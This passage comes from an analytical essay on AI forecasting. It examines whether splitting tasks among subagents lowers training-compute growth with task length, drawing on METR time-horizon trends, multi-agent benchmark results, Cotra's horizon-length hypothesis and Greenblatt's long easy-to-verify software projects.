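Relative changes in performance ranged from an 81% improvement on financial research to a 70% decline on PlanCraft. The average change across all benchmarks and designs was close to zero. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

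The paper reports coordination overheads of 58% to 515%, but measures them in turns rather than tokens. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, and a system with an orchestrator averaged 27.7. The paper reports that the orchestrated system had about a third as many successes per token as the single agent. This is hard to reconcile with equal token budgets, because the two success rates were almost identical at 46.6% and 46.3%. I would therefore not use the successes-per-token figure to estimate compute.

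*PACE* (2026), a review of such comparisons, reaches a similar conclusion for coding and command-line tasks. Across 18 comparisons with equal numbers of iterations, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average, though each comparison covered only 20 tasks. The only positive result was for designs such as debate, which scored 1 to 3 points higher than taking the most common of several independent answers. In these designs several models work on the same question, so the result is not evidence for dividing a task.

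### More agents on the same task

The number of agents also affects integration cost. Kim and colleagues fitted a power law in which total turns grow roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling a large team would multiply turns by about 3.3. If the number of agents grew in proportion to task length, integration cost could grow faster than task length. But they fitted the power law to a few averages from different designs with at most four agents and didn't vary task length, so it is weak evidence about a swarm of 100 subagents that report only to an orchestrator.

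Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build the same eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. Total token use kept rising as they added agents, so one agent used the fewest tokens overall. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which the researchers call the efficient range. Beyond that, tokens per agent rose, so the total grew faster than the number of agents.

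Restricting communication might slow this growth. Wu and colleagues designed a team in which a coordinator handles most messages, but in their comparison, the team used about as many tokens as other multi-agent systems and took longer to finish.

### Independent and dependent parts

Kim and colleagues' two extreme results show how much task structure matters. In the financial tasks, one agent can study company filings while another reads news about regulation, and an orchestrator can combine their findings. In PlanCraft, each action changes what the agent can do next. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item. The multi-agent system assigned separate agents to find the recipe and check the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent, and used much of its budget on messages.

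The two benchmarks scored almost the same on the paper's measure of complexity (0.41 and 0.42), so this measure doesn't predict whether splitting will help. The explanation based on dependence fits better, but Kim and colleagues developed it after examining the results, and the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

Dependencies between subtasks also limit the speed-up. In the web application, suppose the login code and sign-in pages can be written in parallel once the database tables are ready, but the password-reset emails need all three. With 50 steps per part, at least 150 of the 200 steps must run one after another. Adding subagents can't shorten that sequence, and each one needs information about the earlier work.

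Splitting can still help when subtasks depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems with such dependencies. The model solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with a programming environment and sub-calls, and 65.6% when it also had hints about how to divide the problems. Some of this gain may come from being able to run code. On the maths problems, however, the environment and sub-calls lowered success from 26.0% to 5.6% without the hints and raised it to 32.0% with them. The model could often solve connected parts when it knew how they fitted together, but it didn't reliably work out the connections itself.

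This may be even harder in real projects, where some connections become apparent only during the work. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argues that long projects may contain more independent parts than short tasks. Kim and colleagues' experiments can't test this because their single agents averaged only about seven turns.

### What developers would need to publish

The *Kimi K2.5* technical report gives no totals for the tokens or compute used to train the swarm. To show whether orchestration changes how training compute grows with task length, a developer would need to publish:

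- the number of attempts needed to reach the same success rate at several task lengths, for the swarm and for a single agent that can compact its context;
- the tokens and GPU-hours per attempt, with separate figures for the orchestrator, the subagents and the work of combining their results;
- the compute that went into training the subagents before they were frozen, and the sizes of the smaller subagents;
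- separate results for tasks with independent parts and tasks with dependent ones.

The single agent in this comparison should start from the same model as the swarm and get the same amount of further training. Otherwise, any advantage for the swarm could come from its extra training. The dependent tasks are especially important because Moonshot's published speed-ups come from searches that are easy to divide, and the team wrote its training tasks to favour parallel work.

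## What lengthening time horizons imply for forecasts

Developers have not published figures like these, so forecasters mostly rely on METR's time horizons, which are less direct evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the 50% time horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. That horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

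At that pace, the time horizon grows tenfold a year:

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

Developers achieved longer time horizons within their compute budgets, so those budgets could be used to estimate how fast training compute grows with task length. The calculation is short, but its result depends on several factors that nobody has measured publicly.

### The tasks behind the trend

METR has changed its tasks as models have improved. In January 2026, it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the rest take. With the new set, the doubling time of models' time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%.

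In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones.

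Comparing horizons from different task sets can therefore be misleading. Ajeya Cotra of METR notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months would mean a doubling every 7.7 months, less than half the reported pace. Extending the reported trend back from 27 hours gives about 5 hours for February. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the February estimate is too imprecise to show whether growth was slower than reported.

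The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026, on LessWrong) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The calculation below uses only the growth rate, so such an error wouldn't affect it, but an untested bias could. If METR's fastest workers did the hardest tasks, those tasks are longer than their recorded times suggest, and horizons have grown faster than reported.

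Another problem is that a trend starting in 2023 includes some unusually easy progress. Fithian found that among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. In METR's January estimates, time horizons grew from about 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 models to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Three of those roughly four doublings fall in the 2-to-30-minute range. The growth since March 2025 doesn't have this problem, because it started from about an hour.

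### From doubling time to cost growth

Suppose training cost grows in proportion to the time horizon raised to a power *a*. Then:

yearly cost growth = (yearly horizon growth)^a

If *a* is 0.5, training compute rises with the square root of the horizon, so a horizon that grows tenfold each year requires about three times as much compute each year. If *a* is 1, it requires ten times as much, and if *a* is 2, a hundred times as much. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the trend.

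| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon growth per year | Cost growth, a = 0.5 | Cost growth, a = 1 | Cost growth, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023, first task set | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 2.2-fold | 4.6-fold | 21-fold |
| Since 2023, enlarged task set | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.6-fold | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
| Since 2024, enlarged task set | 89 days | 17-fold | 4.2-fold | 17-fold | 300-fold |
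| November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |

Recent public estimates of developers' budgets are scarce. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. It also estimated that about every eight months, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text, a factor of 2.8 a year. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by 11 to 14 each year. These figures are old and mostly describe pre-training, so they are only a rough guide to 2026.

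If we use a factor of 12, the exponent that would exactly use up the budget is:

a = log 12 ÷ log 10 ≈ 1.1

Training compute that grows roughly in proportion to the time horizon would therefore fit the record. But with the same budget, the exponent is 1.6 for METR's first task set and 1.3 for the enlarged one, both measured since 2023. Much of that difference comes from the choice of tasks.

### Why the true exponent stays hidden

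Compute for reinforcement learning may have grown much faster than total training compute. If its share of the total rose from 1% to 50% between March 2025 and November 2026, while the total grew 4.5-fold a year, compute for reinforcement learning would have grown about 47-fold a year. With the 2.8-fold annual gain from better algorithms, effective compute would have grown about 130-fold a year. That would be enough to support the growth in time horizons if the compute required rises with the square of task length (an exponent of 2).

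Such growth can't last, because the share can't exceed 100%. Once the share stopped rising, the budget would again grow 12-fold a year. With an exponent of 2, the time horizon could then grow only 3.5-fold a year, doubling every 6.7 months. This is the reasoning behind the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* forecasts for 2026 or 2027. The essay puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year, close to the rate in this example. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far, possibly because the exponent is lower than 2 or because developers are still raising the share.

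AI research may also have become faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up is due to AI. If algorithms improved twice as fast, their yearly gain would rise from 2.8-fold to 7.8-fold. Effective compute would then grow about 35-fold a year, and the exponent that fits the record would rise from 1.1 to about 1.5.

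Models also generalise beyond the tasks they trained on. In an extreme case, a developer might train a model only on two-hour tasks, and its time horizon might still grow from 5 hours to 50 because each step became more reliable. Training cost would then have no fixed relation to the horizon. Better pre-training can also extend the horizon, since small gains in accuracy per step greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. METR measures the finished model, so its results can't separate these gains from those due to training on longer tasks.

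The exponent also depends on the unit. Suppose the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, but the new model needs half as many steps for each hour of human work. Task length in steps then grows fivefold. If training cost rises tenfold, the exponent is 1 in human hours and 1.4 in steps, and only the second figure describes how cost grows with task length.

Length may not be the main reason that agents fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If small random errors caused most failures, success rates on tasks of similar length should be much more alike. The agent seems instead to have lacked skills that some tasks required, and a developer may be able to train those skills on shorter tasks.

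The trend is also stronger in some fields than in others. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically. Developers have targeted both fields with reinforcement learning. An exponent calculated from software tasks would therefore be a poor guide to work that is harder to score.

### The horizon length hypothesis

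The idea that long tasks need proportionally more training predates today's agents. It was central to Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", which estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI model. Cotra used the term "effective horizon length" for the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A business decision that pays off after a year has a much longer effective horizon than a chess move that immediately loses a piece.

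In her model, training compute was proportional to this horizon:

training compute = compute per second of experience × effective horizon × number of samples

If the effective horizon is an hour instead of a second, training takes 3,600 times as much compute. Cotra didn't know which horizon would apply, so she considered horizons from seconds to years. The choice of horizon changed her forecasts by decades.

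Under this hypothesis, compute grows only in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1), whereas the theorem in *h1* has the required number of rollouts growing exponentially under direct training. A rise from 1 hour to 27 would therefore take 27 times as much compute. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, it rose about 63-fold over those 20 months, which would have been enough.

However, the record doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because the effective horizon of a long task can be short. A model that learns from text gets feedback on every token, and much of what it learns is useful for tasks that take hours. Subtask rewards similarly shorten the effective horizon. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* raises a similar objection about transfer and curricula. METR's data could hardly refute the hypothesis either, because its defenders can always reply that the effective horizon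 was shorter than the task.

### The view that each extension costs much more

Some sceptics, including the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis, expect each extension of an agent's time horizon to need steeply more compute. The scarcity of successful rollouts on long tasks and Ord's estimate of information per token could both support this view. The conclusion follows if agents must practise on tasks nearly as long as those they will perform, and if nothing else provides a usable reward.

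A "steep" rise in training cost with task length could mean a power law with a large exponent or exponential growth, and the two lead to very different forecasts. If cost doubles with every three hours added to the time horizon, a budget that grows 12-fold a year pays for 3.6 doublings a year. The horizon would then grow linearly, by about 11 hours a year.

Measured horizons have not grown by equal amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 1 hour in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours late that year, a gain of about 4 hours in nine months. Over the next year, the best public models gained about 22 hours. The task sets differ, but an error large enough to make these gains equal would be surprising. Exponential growth in cost per human hour therefore seems unlikely, unless developers' budgets grew far faster than any public estimate. A large exponent such as 2 is still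 possible, for the reasons given above.

Other evidence fits the sceptics better. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from August 2025, revisits arguments that larger reinforcement learning runs might quickly bring horizons to eight hours. Developers scaled up this training, but it produced no very large jumps. The doubling time shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025, the kind of improvement one would expect if each extension took a lot of additional compute.

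In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. He compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with METR-style horizons extrapolated from the models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated horizons.

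If horizons on real work grew only threefold a year, a 12-fold budget would imply an exponent of 2.3 instead of 1.1. But Naam compares an extrapolation with data from two companies rather than comparing two measurements on the same tasks, and four months is a short time to estimate a trend from. Internal work also depends on context that METR's self-contained tasks leave out. Earlier in 2026, Greenblatt put the gap between METR's tasks and randomly selected tasks inside AI companies at only a factor of two or three, and thought it wasn't growing quickly. Some of the disagreement may come from the required success rate, since an agent can be fairly good at long tasks without being reliable.

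Evidence from tasks that require judgement supports the same conclusion. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. If poor judgement is what limits agents on long projects, training on more long software tasks with automatic tests may extend METR's measured horizon much more than the horizon for research.

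### Cotra's argument that long projects divide more easily

In a March 2026 essay, Cotra considers almost the opposite possibility. She argues that people can divide work more easily as projects get longer. Debugging one failing test takes an hour and is nearly impossible to share, because each step depends on everything the programmer has just learned. A simple browser game takes a day and has separate parts, but they keep affecting one another, so one person can probably finish it fastest.

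In a month-long project, by contrast, several people can build, say, the checkout and inventory pages at the same time, and a written design helps even someone working alone. Projects that take years of work nearly always have milestones and several workers. On this view, most year-long software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

In the extreme version of the argument, agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks could also make progress on projects of any size. Some would manage the project and others would carry out the parts, using written records in place of a shared memory. Cotra's colleague Tom proposes measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need to complete it. If this is the better measure, the usual time horizon, which is based on one person working alone, should start to grow faster than exponentially at about the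 point where the team's time diverges from the individual's. Cotra suggested in March that this could be happening around that time.

She doubts that the extreme version fully holds. People on a project benefit from an overall understanding that isn't in the written tasks. She guesses that dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers to do without this understanding might take two months.

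The argument depends heavily on that guess. If planning always takes a third as long as the project, an agent with a two-month horizon can plan a six-month project, and one with a four-month horizon can plan a year-long project. Splitting then gives a constant-factor gain, tripling the length of project an agent can manage at every level of ability. Horizons would grow faster than the agent's own ability only if planning took a shrinking share of longer projects, or if agents could divide the planning too. For example, if planning time rose with the square root of project length, doubling an agent's horizon would quadruple the length of project it could plan.

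The record so far doesn't show the faster growth. Kinniment and colleagues report a steady doubling time, with horizons of up to 27 hours. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which is close to that figure. After the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours for the kinds of software tasks then in METR's set. At the reported pace, going from 27 to 100 hours would take almost seven more months. The new tasks are harder, though, so the November figure doesn't directly test her second forecast.

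METR's tasks are also poorly suited to detecting this effect, because METR excludes work that is trivial to split and 27 hours is still well below the month-long projects in Cotra's argument. In June 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. Splitting the work would not necessarily help with either problem, because an orchestrator that misunderstands the goal will assign the wrong subtasks.

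### Greenblatt's evidence from tasks that are easy to check

Agents can already do much longer software tasks if they can easily check their own work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt describes two projects that would take a person between 3 and 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and AI agents then completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work with little further help. The code was low quality, and the agents often chose poor priorities or stopped too early, but one result approached or surpassed a large commercial program in some respects.

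He estimates that, as of 1 March 2026, public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is around 20 times as long as their horizon on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be only about four times as long. He thinks the horizon at 90% reliability is much shorter.

His explanation depends more on checking the work than on dividing it. An agent first writes a set of tests, then keeps changing the program until more of them pass. A bad decision does little lasting damage because a test exposes it and the agent tries again. The steepest estimates of compute cost assume that one wrong step ruins the task, which isn't the case when the agent can recover this way.

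The earlier formula for compounding errors shows how much this can matter. Let *p* be the accuracy per step and *r* the share of errors that the agent finds and repairs. The task length that it completes half the time is then about:

length ≈ 0.69 ÷ [(1 − p) × (1 − r)]

At 99% accuracy per step, repairing 90% of errors raises the task length an agent can complete half the time from 69 steps to about 690, and repairing 95% raises it to about 1,390. If the agent repaired every error, the length would have no limit. Greenblatt therefore expects each doubling to become easier than the last beyond some point, and thinks that progress on these tasks has already passed it. The formula alone doesn't establish either claim, because each doubling requires halving the share of errors the agent fails to repair, and the last errors may be the hardest to find.

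In his experiments, he ran finished models rather than training them, and allowed a budget of about what a person would cost for the same work. At that price, a training group of ten rollouts on a one-year project would cost as much as ten years of human work. He thinks training models at the scale at which people will use them is generally unviable, but that skills learned on cheaper tasks may transfer without much difficulty. If so, agents can complete projects far longer than any they trained on, and a forecast that scales training cost in proportion to project length will be much too pessimistic for this kind of work.

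The same methods worked less well for research. When asked to improve an AI system that was already well optimised, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They mostly tried small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. Adding more attempts and subagents is of limited use if the agents can't tell which direction is promising.

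Cotra's and Greenblatt's arguments are hard to test separately because many large software projects are both easy to divide and easy to check. Some tasks have only one of these properties. Writing fifty help pages is easy to divide but hard to score automatically. A complex algorithm may be easy to test even if it is hard to build in independent pieces, and Greenblatt says agents that work by gradual improvement are weak at such software. Measuring time horizons separately on these two kinds of task would show whether ease of division or ease of checking matters more.

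### What the next doublings would look like

The invented example in the first section assumed that flat training takes four times as much compute each time task length doubles. The next table applies that assumption to time horizons, starting from 27 hours, and shows the months until each doubling if effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The constant-factor row assumes that splitting cuts training compute to a quarter, which allows exactly one more doubling with the same compute.

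| Effect of splitting | 54 hours | 108 hours | 216 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth, with cost proportional to length | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Constant-factor saving | at once | 6.7 | 13.4 |
| Moved cost, with no overall saving | 6.7 | 13.4 | 20.1 |

Under these assumptions, the constant-factor saving is ahead at first, and both methods reach a 108-hour horizon after 6.7 months. Slower cost growth is ahead only at the third doubling, by about three months. That lead is smaller than the possible error from human completion times, which is a factor of 2.3 in the horizon, or about four months at the current pace. A series of constant-factor improvements, each adopted as the previous one ran out, could look like slower cost growth for even longer.

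Developers have also been using some of these methods for a while, for example in Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2, so the reported doubling time may already include gains from splitting. If splitting made compute cost grow more slowly with task length, the current pace could continue with ordinary budget growth. If it only saved a fixed share of compute, progress should slow once most developers have adopted it, although a rising budget for reinforcement learning could hide the slowdown for some time.

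If splitting mainly shifts compute elsewhere rather than reducing it, horizons should lengthen fastest on tasks whose parts are independent, and more slowly on tasks like the login bug, where each discovery changes what to do next. The tokens used per finished project should also grow faster than project length, as orchestrators use more of them for planning, checking and repairs. METR could look for both patterns by reporting horizons at several spending limits and grouping tasks by how much their parts depend on each other, but it would need many more long tasks. In January it had human timings for only five tasks of eight hours or more, and a 216-hour task is more than five weeks of full-time work.
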